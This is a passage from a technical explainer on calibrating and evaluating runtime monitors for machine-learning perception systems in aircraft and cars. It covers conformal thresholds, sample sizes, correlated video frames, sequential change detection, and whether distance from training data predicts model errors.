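This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, unlike the beta curve that the air-taxi team fitted to its image properties. It holds whether the detector is good or poor. However, the number of examples, n, must be at least 1/ε − 1. With 98 examples and a budget of 1 per cent, the threshold would have to be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which does not exist.

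Equal scores make the rule more cautious. Distances between on-off patterns are whole numbers. The stop-sign monitor described earlier raised alarms on 7.08 per cent of images at distance 2 and 4.58 per cent at distance 3, so a 5 per cent budget would require distance 3.

The budget applies to normal inputs as a whole. If a tenth of them are night images, the monitor could reject 10 per cent of the night images and none of the others, and still keep to 1 per cent overall. If night images later made up half of normal inputs, the false-alarm rate would rise to 5 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a remedy for each problem. Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which requires at least 99 examples per group for a 1 per cent budget. If they know how the mix has changed, they can give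 more weight to calibration examples from the groups that have become more common.

### The luck of the calibration sample

The 1 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, but they draw only one. If its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the monitor uses it. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the actual false-alarm rate, which for continuous scores is

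Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋

where these brackets mean rounding down. For 999 examples and a budget of 1 per cent, this is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The formula gives these results for three sizes of calibration set:

| Calibration examples | Rank of the threshold | Actual rate in the middle 90% of cases | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
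|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99th | 0.05% to 3.0% | 37% |
| 999 | 990th | 0.54% to 1.57% | 46% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th | 0.84% to 1.17% | 49% |

More data narrows the range, but the chance of going over budget stays near one half because the method aims at the budget itself.

*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With a budget of 10 per cent, that many typically keep the actual rate between 8 and 12 per cent. The advice is less suitable for a strict monitor, because the spread grows relative to the budget as the budget shrinks. Bates and colleagues note that this relative spread is roughly 1/√(nε) for n examples and a budget of ε. With 1,000 examples, it is a tenth at a budget of 10 per cent but almost a third at 1 per cent, where reducing it to a tenth would take about 10,000 examples.

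Christensen and colleagues tested their kernel method's threshold with calibration sets of 250 to 2,500 records. With the allowed false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, they report rates from 0.63 to 1.10 per cent over 20 repetitions. Those figures are presumably averages, because rates from single calibration sets of 250 records would vary far more.

A developer with one calibration set may prefer a limit on the false-alarm rate that probably holds for that set. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, fix the worst acceptable rate and the confidence they want, then use the beta distribution to find a rank that meets both. They study error estimates for engineering models, but the calculation also applies to alarms. With 999 examples, 95 per cent confidence in a rate of at most 1 per cent requires the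 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, but the higher threshold lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

### How few normal examples will do

The most cautious threshold that n examples can supply is their largest score. Let q be the score that exactly 1 per cent of normal inputs exceed. The largest calibration score is below q only if all n examples are below q, and for independent examples the probability of that is 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of normal inputs exceed the largest score, n has to satisfy

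0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

The developers therefore need 299 normal examples. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) reports that nuclear engineers have used this calculation, called Wilks' formula, since the early 1990s. A table in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) shows that the number rises to 459 for 99 per cent confidence.

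However, the largest score is an unreliable threshold. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a simulation with samples of 59, the number needed for 95 per cent confidence of covering 95 per cent of cases. Of 1,000 repeat samples, 234 had a higher maximum than the first sample. A single corrupted image among the 299 could also set the threshold so high that the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits*, a guide from a US national laboratory, therefore requires that the data have no outliers. With 473 examples, developers can use the second-largest score at the same confidence, so one bad image does much less harm.

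### Alarms per hour

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour. With 999 calibration examples, the actual number could easily be 600 or 1,700, depending on which examples were drawn.

An average of one false alarm an hour requires a per-frame budget of 1/108,000, for which the split-conformal formula needs at least 107,999 calibration frames. For 95 per cent confidence of staying within that budget, a threshold set at the largest score needs about 323,500 frames, or three hours of video, and even that assumes the frames are independent.

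The workload also depends on how rare real problems are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are abnormal and the monitor detects all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it rejects 999 normal inputs too, so 91 per cent of its alarms are false. When someone has to investigate each alarm, as with suspected fraud, Bates and colleagues suggest limiting the share of alarms that are false rather than the share of normal inputs rejected. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, works with conformal scores on a batch of inputs, though again only on average over calibration sets.

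Few systems have only one check. If a monitor has ten checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the combined rate is 1 per cent if they all reject the same inputs and 10 per cent if they never overlap. If they are independent, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent

The drone's four image properties would together reject up to 4 per cent of normal images if the team cut off half a per cent at each end of each distribution. The safe solution is to divide the total allowed rejection rate among the properties. For a total of 1 per cent, an equal split gives each property 0.25 per cent, which requires a calibration set of at least 399 examples for each. A team might instead give a larger share to the check that detects the worst hazard.

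Pál and Makai (2005) point out in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that the usual version of Wilks' formula is wrong when an analysis sets limits on two or more quantities at once. For two quantities, each with its largest observed value as the limit, the number of examples needed rises from 299 to 473.

Dividing the budget wastes some of it when the checks overlap. Developers can avoid this by converting each check's value to its percentile in the training data and using the highest percentile as a single combined score. They then calibrate that score on the calibration set. The total stays within budget however much the checks overlap, because the rank argument applies to the combined score.

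### Frames from the same flight

Every sample size so far assumes independent examples. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames are about ten seconds of video. If the drone was hovering, the frames are nearly identical and provide very little information about other sites or other weather.

Hodge and colleagues observe that developers often assume training, test and runtime data are drawn independently from one distribution. Video violates this assumption in two ways.

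The first is that a random split puts near-copies in both the training and calibration sets. If frame 100 of a flight is in the training set and frame 101 is in the calibration set, frame 101 gets an artificially low score. The calibration set is then not independent of the training set, and the threshold will be too low for a new flight. The ecologists' species maps had the same problem when random folds left most test sites with a training site nearby.

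The second is that even a properly separated calibration set contains less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per flight, and ρ is the correlation between whether one frame exceeds the threshold and whether another frame from the same flight does. With 20 flights of 500 frames each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 196 independent ones, fewer than the 299 that Wilks' formula requires.

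Developers can fix the first problem by assigning each whole flight to either training or calibration. Whether they need to hold out larger groups than flights depends on where the system will operate. If an aircraft will use runways that are absent from the training data, the developers should hold out whole runways. If it will always use the same four runways but in new weather, they can hold out whole days. Splitting only by flight would make the landing system look better on new runways than it is, because the calibration flights would show runways that the detector was trained on.

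Developers can also apply the rank argument to flights instead of frames, using the highest score in each calibration flight as that flight's score. If they set the threshold at the highest score from 19 calibration flights, the chance that a new flight contains any false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This holds however strongly the frames within a flight depend on each other, provided that the flights are comparable and independent. A limit per flight is also more useful to a pilot than a rate per frame, but it requires many calibration flights: at least 99 for a 1 per cent limit.

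Dependence between frames also undermines a common way of suppressing false alarms, which is to respond only after several consecutive frames raise an alarm. If each frame independently had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, five in a row would occur about once in ten years of continuous video. In practice, false alarms come in bursts because whatever caused the first, such as an odd shadow, is still there in the next frame. If the 1,080 false alarms in an hour come in 36 bursts of 30 frames, waiting for five in a row still leaves 36 interruptions.

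### Limiting missed hazards

The calibration so far involves no hazards. A monitor that ignored the image and raised an alarm at random on 1 per cent of inputs would have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent but miss 99 per cent of hazards. Christensen and colleagues write that their guarantee "controls false exclusion only". In their tests, the monitor rejected 93.6 to 99.8 per cent of points outside the domain, but they could measure this only because they had invented the domains. On photographs, the best detector in the comparison described earlier accepted 45 per cent of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

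To limit missed hazards, developers need examples of hazards, such as inputs on which the model gave a wrong answer. They can then apply the rank argument from the lowest score upwards. Suppose they have 99 labelled failures and are willing to miss 10 per cent. They sort the failures' scores and set the threshold at the tenth smallest. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, and it scores below the threshold and is missed only if it takes one of the lowest ten.

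*A Gentle Introduction* describes a more general version for errors that vary in size. In one example, a model marks tumour pixels in medical images, and calibration keeps the average share of tumour pixels it misses below 10 per cent.

The two limits can conflict. If the 990th smallest normal score is 0.8 and the tenth smallest failure score is 0.6, the threshold must be at least 0.8 to stay within the false-alarm budget and at most 0.6 to catch enough failures. No threshold does both, so the developers have to find a better score, accept more of one kind of error, or restrict where the system operates. Calibration on normal data alone would not reveal this conflict before deployment.

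When some missed errors and some false alarms are unavoidable, developers can choose a threshold by comparing the harm each does. In the invented batch of 1,000 images, the model makes 80 errors, and the developers try four thresholds. The last two columns show the total harm, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Threshold | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Cost if a missed error counts as 2 | Cost if it counts as 20 |
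|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 9 | 129 | 1,209 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 46 | 106 | 646 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 184 | 208 | 424 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 460 | 468 | 540 |

The best threshold is 0.7 if a missed error is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if it is 20 times as bad. Choosing between the two doesn't require an exact ratio. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 18 more errors but rejects 138 more correct outputs, so it is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

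Both methods depend on where the labelled failures came from. If all 99 failures are blurred images, the 10 per cent limit doesn't cover failures caused by a new kind of road sign. The cost calculation also requires errors to be about as common in the test set as in real operation. Developers can usually collect thousands of normal inputs, but their failure examples are mostly of kinds they already know about, so the limit on missed hazards will generally be less trustworthy than the limit on false alarms.

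### Comparing a window with the training set

Some changes are too small to detect in any single input. For example, a slightly dirty lens may raise every score a little without pushing any over the threshold. A monitor can detect such a change by comparing a window of recent inputs with the training set.

SafeML is a group of methods that do this. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, worked out how to choose its window size and threshold. For each feature, SafeML stores the training set's cumulative distribution F(x), the share of training values that are at most x. It computes the same curve for the window and measures the distance between the two. The simplest of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

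D = max over x of |F_training(x) − F_window(x)|

The window size is a compromise between reliability and delay. Farhad and colleagues chose it by power analysis, which finds the number of samples needed to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. For a shift in an average, with a large training set, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the textbook formula is

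n ≈ 7.85 / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 32 frames, or about a second of video. A shift of a quarter takes 126 frames, and a shift of a tenth takes 785, or 26 seconds.

Farhad and colleagues ran their main tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a simulated driver whose style was safe, moderate or dangerous. The safe driver stayed 30 per cent below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, while the dangerous one drove 30 per cent above it and ignored the signs. Power analysis showed that they needed at most 91 samples for any style. They multiplied this by 1.3 as a margin and settled on 120 frames, which take four seconds to collect at 30 frames a second. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 80 metres in that time. The margin may be too small, because power analysis assumes independent samples and consecutive frames are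 not independent.

They set the threshold from labelled failures. They started with the distance between the misclassified test examples and a sample of the training set, then raised the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation while tracking true and false alarms. The starting point was reasonable because, for the model they chose, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance averaged 0.083 for misclassified examples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones.

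For moderate driving, three of the four distance measures (all but Kolmogorov–Smirnov) had a setting that separated good windows from bad ones acceptably. For dangerous driving, Farhad and colleagues describe the balance of true and false alarms as "exceptionally worse", so a threshold that works for one style of driving evidently can't be relied on for another. The results were similar in two other simulated towns.

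Even the good result came from an easy test, because Farhad and colleagues counted a window as bad only if the model was wrong on all 120 frames, and set the standard for a good window at 80 per cent accuracy. A window with 60 errors was neither good nor bad, but a monitor in use would have to handle such windows.

The SafeML paper also tests its method on German traffic signs. The network classified 99.73 per cent of the images correctly, which left too few errors to study, so one class of sign was left out of training and accuracy fell to 97.5 per cent. The distances then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most of the errors came from the missing class, so the result mainly shows that SafeML can recognise a collection of unfamiliar signs. But a car would meet one such sign among many familiar ones. A single frame in a window of 120 can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov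 distance by at most 1/120, so a window monitor cannot replace a check on each frame.

Without labelled failures, developers can calibrate a window threshold by rank. They compute the distance for one window from each held-out normal flight, sort the distances and apply the split-conformal formula. This is safer than using a textbook formula for combining evidence, which can fail even when all the inputs are independent, as Bates and colleagues show for Fisher's method, a standard way to pool many test results into one. All the inputs in a batch share one calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them all look unusual at once. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is about 20 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

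### Limiting false alarms over time

When a monitor tests one window after another, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Four-second windows give 900 tests an hour. If each test has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within seven minutes is 65 per cent.

Conformal martingales can limit the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. The idea is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. For each input it computes u, the share of reference scores that are no higher than the new score, and multiplies its wealth by

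1 + η(u − ½)

where η is the size of the bet. While inputs are normal, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy can expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises its alarm at a wealth of 100, the chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains in describing software for such tests.

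Suppose η is 1 and a fault pushes every score to the 90th percentile of the reference set. Each input then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so it grows from 1 to 100 in 14 inputs. None of those scores would have exceeded a 1 per cent threshold.

Faults seldom occur at the start, so a fixed bet has typically lost wealth by the time one appears. Its average gain on normal inputs is zero, but a loss of 40 per cent followed by a gain of 40 per cent leaves 84 per cent of the original wealth. With η = 1, the typical loss is about 4 per cent per input. After 1,000 normal inputs, the monitor needs about 150 faulty ones to reach a wealth of 100, and after 10,000 it needs about 1,360.

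Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the starting wealth among many bettors, who each start betting at a different time. The bettor who starts just after the fault has lost nothing. That bettor's share of the wealth is small, but in the example a share of roughly 1/10,000 would grow to 100 after only about 41 faulty inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the length of the normal period, and that no method with the same lifelong limit on false alarms can do fundamentally better. In tests on simulated data and artificially corrupted photographs, where changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, their monitor detected the changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

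Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, use a similar restarting scheme and reach the same logarithmic rate. In one simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations in the average, their method detected the change about 350 times faster than the original martingale when the change came at the latest point they tried.

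Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also compare two ways of stating the false-alarm budget. A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a system where one would be extremely expensive. Most systems can tolerate an occasional false alarm, so developers can instead set the average time until the first. That average can be long even when early alarms are likely. For example, a monitor that is equally likely to raise its first false alarm immediately or after 200 hours averages 100 hours. They therefore also limit early alarms directly, so that if the average is set to at least 100 hours, the chance of a false alarm in the first hour is at most 1 per cent.

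The choice of reference set matters as much as the betting. In the original method, each new score joins the reference set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a fault, the scores of faulty inputs therefore enter the set and make later faulty inputs look ordinary. A fixed reference set avoids this, but it is only a sample. If its scores happen to be slightly low, normal inputs will always look slightly unusual, and the monitor's betting wealth will eventually grow large even without a fault.

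Liu and colleagues, following earlier work by Shaer and others, subtract a correction from the result of each bet to cover possible error in the reference set. With 999 reference scores and 95 per cent confidence, the simplest version of the correction requires the average of u to rise from 0.5 to above 0.543 before the bets make a gain. With 10,000 scores, it only has to rise above 0.514. The 5 per cent chance that the correction is too small adds to the chance of a false alarm, so a nominal limit of 1 per cent allows a chance of up to about 6 per cent.

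Some monitors omit such a correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) repeatedly compares a live stream with one frozen reference set, and states that the false-alarm limit is checked by experiment, not proved. The experiment used 50 streams without any change. By the same calculation that gave 299, even no false alarms in 50 streams would show only that the false-alarm rate per stream is below 5.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

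All of these guarantees also require normal inputs to arrive in no particular order. Video from a vehicle doesn't meet this requirement. An ordinary sunset, for example, raises the scores of thousands of consecutive frames, so a martingale would flag it as a fault. The monitor could instead bet once per flight, on a frame chosen at random. That makes the guarantee credible again if the flights are independent, but the monitor would need 14 flights to detect the fault in the example above.

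## Whether distance from the training data predicts model errors

A calibrated threshold keeps false alarms within a set limit, but the alarms are useful only if inputs far from the training data tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. Most of the methods described so far assume that they are.

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't evaluate a monitor by how well it detects inputs far from the training data. Developers want to detect inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those it gets wrong, and distance from the training data is only a proxy for that. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input, in which case the monitor discards a good output, or wrong about a familiar one, in which case the monitor lets the error through. Developers with a labelled test set don't need the proxy to evaluate a monitor, because they can run the model on the test set and count how many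 errors the monitor rejects.

Completely new kinds of object are a partial exception, since rejecting one is never a false alarm. But the model will still make errors on familiar objects, which a novelty detector is designed to accept.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Any real detector makes mistakes, which would make it harder to test the assumption, so Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one. They knew which images came from the ordinary test set and which they had added from elsewhere, so the simulated detector could reject exactly the added ones.

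The study used three collections of small images: objects in ten classes, objects in 100 classes, and house numbers. It paired each collection with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three had new kinds of content, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had images altered by adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make a model fail. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

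In the 18 scenarios with new content, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of model errors (median recall below 0.93). It missed more in the scenarios with degraded images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

Even 93 per cent is too favourable for a system that mostly receives familiar inputs, because the figure depends on how many of the test images are new. Suppose a model is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every new one. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect novelty detector stops 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95 per cent. If only 100 of 10,000 images are new, the model makes 100 errors on those and about 495 on the familiar ones. The same detector then stops only 17 per cent of the errors, because most of them are on familiar images.

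Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios, both on detecting unfamiliar images and on detecting errors, and the results differed. The box monitor, for example, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. A team that chooses a detector from published novelty benchmarks may therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

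Real detectors can also fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs when these share features with familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random training-class image only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A detector of this kind therefore relies on two assumptions, either of which can be false: that unfamiliar inputs have unusual features, and that the model is wrong about them.

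### Leaving the model's mistakes out of the reference set

If a monitor is meant to detect errors, training examples that the model gets wrong should not count as normal. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. That is only 0.25 per cent, but a single outlier can greatly widen a box monitor's limits.

They built a simple box monitor with and without the misclassified training images and tested both versions in all 54 scenarios.

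| Reference set | Share of model errors rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gain is small but so consistent that it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). A statistical test also found a slight loss in the last column, too small to show after rounding. The change takes little work, since developers only have to run the training set through the model and drop the mistakes. A detector that uses class means would presumably benefit less, because removing 127 images barely changes an average over 50,000.

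### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured how well different kinds of monitors detect errors in a landing system. They tuned YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images, which show 79 other runways.

Each image had to pass three monitors in series. Before the model ran, the first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted landing cone, and the second checked the air taxi's four image properties against the training images. After the model ran, a box monitor checked the internal features of each detected runway.

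In the table, the last two columns follow from the figures that Dario and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
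| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped about half of the errors, cutting the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. They also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the model had handled correctly (0.311 out of 0.798). Much of the improvement comes from rejecting so many images, since rejecting the same number at random would have cut the residual hazard to 0.120.

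The image-property monitor, which measures distance from the training data, did hardly better than chance. The model was wrong on 21 per cent of the images the monitor rejected and 20 per cent of those it accepted. The monitor rejected only about 420 images, so the difference may be luck. The internal-feature monitor stopped almost as many errors with less than half the loss of availability, probably because it takes into account how the model processed the image.

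The landing-cone monitor's figures were nearly as poor, but its purpose is to enforce the conditions under which people have agreed to rely on the model, so it should reject an image from outside the cone even if the model is right. About a fifth of the test images came from outside the cone. On ordinary approaches the share should be much smaller, and the monitor would make the model unavailable less often.

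Dario and colleagues see the three monitors as complementary, and the results support this. The monitors stopped a total of 0.127 when used separately and 0.097 when used together. Three independent monitors would have stopped about 0.102 together, so these mostly caught different errors. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

### Degraded images that the model can handle

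A second experiment degraded the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel), each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the landing-cone monitor could not detect these changes. The table shows some of the results.

| Test images | Model wrong | Rejected by image properties | Rejected by internal features |
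|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 99.8% | 15% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 13% |

With mild camera noise, the runway detector was still right on 68 per cent of the images, but the image-property monitor rejected practically all the images. This effectively switched the detector off, which is the only reason the monitor's residual hazard was zero. The monitor rejected about two correct outputs for every error it stopped.

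This is because the monitor's limits describe only the training images, not how much noise the model tolerates. Those images were clean and synthetic, so a little noise probably pushed the edge value outside its range. If developers improved the detector until it was right on 95 per cent of noisy images but did not change the monitor's reference set, the monitor would still reject nearly all of them.

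Under frosted blur, the model's error rate almost doubled, but the image-property monitor still rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same as without blur. It also performed slightly worse than random rejection, because the model was wrong on 31 per cent of the rejected images and 41 per cent of the accepted ones. The monitor rejected more images in fog than under blur, even though fog reduced the model's accuracy less.

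The internal-feature monitor did little better, stopping only 6 per cent of the errors under severe noise. This is probably because it checks the features of a detected runway, and when noise hides the runway completely, there is no detection to check.

Dario and colleagues defend the high rejection rate as a precaution. Such degradation is rare, so rejecting every degraded image loses few outputs overall. If one image in 1,000 were noisy, the loss would be less than 0.1 per cent of all outputs. Rejecting foggy images is also correct because the system's stated domain requires clear daylight. The defence is weaker for sensor noise, because a noisy camera will probably stay noisy for the whole approach, leaving the crew without the system for the landing.

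A stronger case for novelty monitoring is that developers can't measure a model's accuracy in a condition that nobody has labelled. Dario and colleagues could count the correct outputs under noise only because they had added the noise themselves, to images with known answers. Without labels, developers cannot tell whether the model is right 68 per cent of the time or 18. The error rate on the ordinary test set doesn't tell them either, since that set contains no such images. Rejecting the input is then a precaution against an unknown error rate, and the case for it doesn't depend on the model being wrong.

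Guérin and colleagues' results limit this argument but don't refute it. Once developers have labelled examples from a condition, they can measure the model's error rate there and should use that instead of distance. A novelty alarm can prompt this work. Hodge and colleagues note that it can also lead to retraining both the model and the detector and revising the safety case.

### Where the detector's boundary should lie

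Most research judges a detector by how well it separates two sets of test images. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, start from what a safety argument needs. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, H the operating domain that people have specified, and C the set of inputs on which the model is certain of its answer. They propose two requirements for the detector:

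- A must lie inside H. If the system is not meant for snow, the detector must reject snowy images.
- A must lie inside C. If the model is uncertain, the detector must reject the input.

Two more requirements apply to the whole system. A report of "uncertain" counts as a correct output, and when the system is certain, its error rate must be below a stated limit. H and C don't have to be related, so a team can check the two requirements on the detector separately. Cheng and colleagues add that the detector doesn't have to produce a meaningful probability. It may be enough to show the model's error rate on accepted inputs is below the limit.

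The overlap between the runway monitors' rejections implies that the image-property monitor accepted about 77 per cent of the images from outside the landing cone. On its own it is far from meeting the first requirement, because an aircraft can be badly placed in ordinary light. Putting the landing-cone monitor in front of it solves this problem, since an image then has to pass both. The combination still doesn't meet the error limit. The model was wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that passed all three monitors, an error rate no safety case would allow.

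Nobody can check every possible input, so Cheng and colleagues propose statistical tests on samples. For the first requirement, the sample must include real data from outside H. A car maker could collect this data by first selling the sensors in a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all sorts of conditions. It would restrict the domain only when it later upgraded the feature to automated driving. If the detector accepted none of 299 independent inputs from outside the domain, the calculation given earlier for false alarms would show with 95 per cent confidence that it accepts fewer than 1 per cent of such inputs.

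The second requirement needs a measure of certainty other than the model's own confidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to an input and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. They also warn against domains that a detector cannot recognise. If the domain is the city of Munich, no ordinary detector can tell its streets from those of another German city, so the specification should describe visible attributes such as weather.

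A detector that rejects everything meets both containment requirements, so the requirements must be combined with a limit on lost availability. Cheng and colleagues do not set one.

### Labelling conditions by their effect on the model

A monitor can also learn directly from the model's failures. At the University of York, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, deliberately degrade images, measure how much the model suffers, and train a second network to recognise the harmful degrees of degradation. The method has seven steps:

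1. List the factors that could impair the model and find a way to simulate each one.
2. Apply every combination of factors and strengths to a set of clean images.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on each degraded set.
4. Label each set according to accuracy limits from the system's safety analysis.
5. Pool the labelled images and split them into training and test data.
6. Train the monitor to predict the label from an image.
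7. Test the monitor.

They tried this with a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98 per cent accurate on clean images. The factors were haze and blur. Haze of strength ε mixes each pixel x with a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Applying each factor at five strengths produced 25 degraded sets of 4,110 images. The car could drive normally if accuracy was at least 70 per cent, had to limit its speed if accuracy was between 40 and 70 per cent, and had to stop or hand over to a person if it was below 40 per cent. Fifteen sets fell in the top band, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. The trained monitor assigned 92 per cent of the test images to the right band.

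This avoids the mistake with mild noise because a condition counts as dangerous only if the model performs badly in it. Under the same limits, the runway detector would operate normally in medium fog (74 per cent correct), with restrictions in mild noise (68 per cent) and medium frosted blur (61 per cent), and not at all in severe noise (18 per cent).

The 92 per cent figure should be treated with some caution. A monitor that always chose the top band would score 60 per cent. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so different versions of the same sign could end up on both sides of the split. The training and test data also contained the same strengths of haze and blur. Vardal and colleagues present the trial as a simple demonstration and say that realistic cases will probably need more factors. Five factors at five strengths each would need 3,125 sets.

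Each label also describes the conditions for a whole set of images, so the model could be wrong on up to 30 per cent of images in the "normal" band without triggering an alarm. A car could use the method to decide when to slow down in haze, but not to detect which sign the classifier is about to misread.

### Learning from simulated failures

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line using images from a camera on the wing. A single bad estimate may do no harm, so they counted a failure only when the aircraft itself strayed too far from the line for too long.

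They ran 500 taxiing simulations with random times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. At each moment, they recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft was within its limits shortly afterwards. They started this check five time steps ahead so that the monitor would learn to warn before the aircraft strayed. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to predict failure. They left the camera image and the network's output out of the tree because the monitor should not depend on the component it checks.

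The first monitor raised alarms mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow confused the network. The alarms became much rarer when heavy cloud removed the shadow. Torfah and colleagues took this as a sign that the training images might not include clear afternoons. In earlier work on the same network, retraining with such images had removed the problem.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Data on weather and time could not reveal these marks. Once skid marks were added to the recorded conditions, the new monitor switched to a safe controller after ten time steps over a marked stretch and switched back when the stretch ended.

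Adding the skid marks took human investigation, but software can do part of the refinement. Torfah and colleagues describe a loop that starts with a candidate monitor and simulates the system with and without it. The software treats each missed failure or needless alarm as a counterexample and uses it to correct the monitor before trying again. The loop stops when the monitor meets a chosen standard. It can adjust a rule about skid marks only if someone has made skid marks one of the inputs.

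In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) develop this approach further. They argue that monitors learned purely from recorded observations need a lot of data and are often inaccurate. Their method learns a model of how the system moves between states, with a range for each transition probability. The monitor then assumes the worst case within these ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations. Further simulation narrows the ranges where the monitor performs badly.

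### What the training data still contribute

A monitor trained on examples of failures can miss failures that differ from those examples. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

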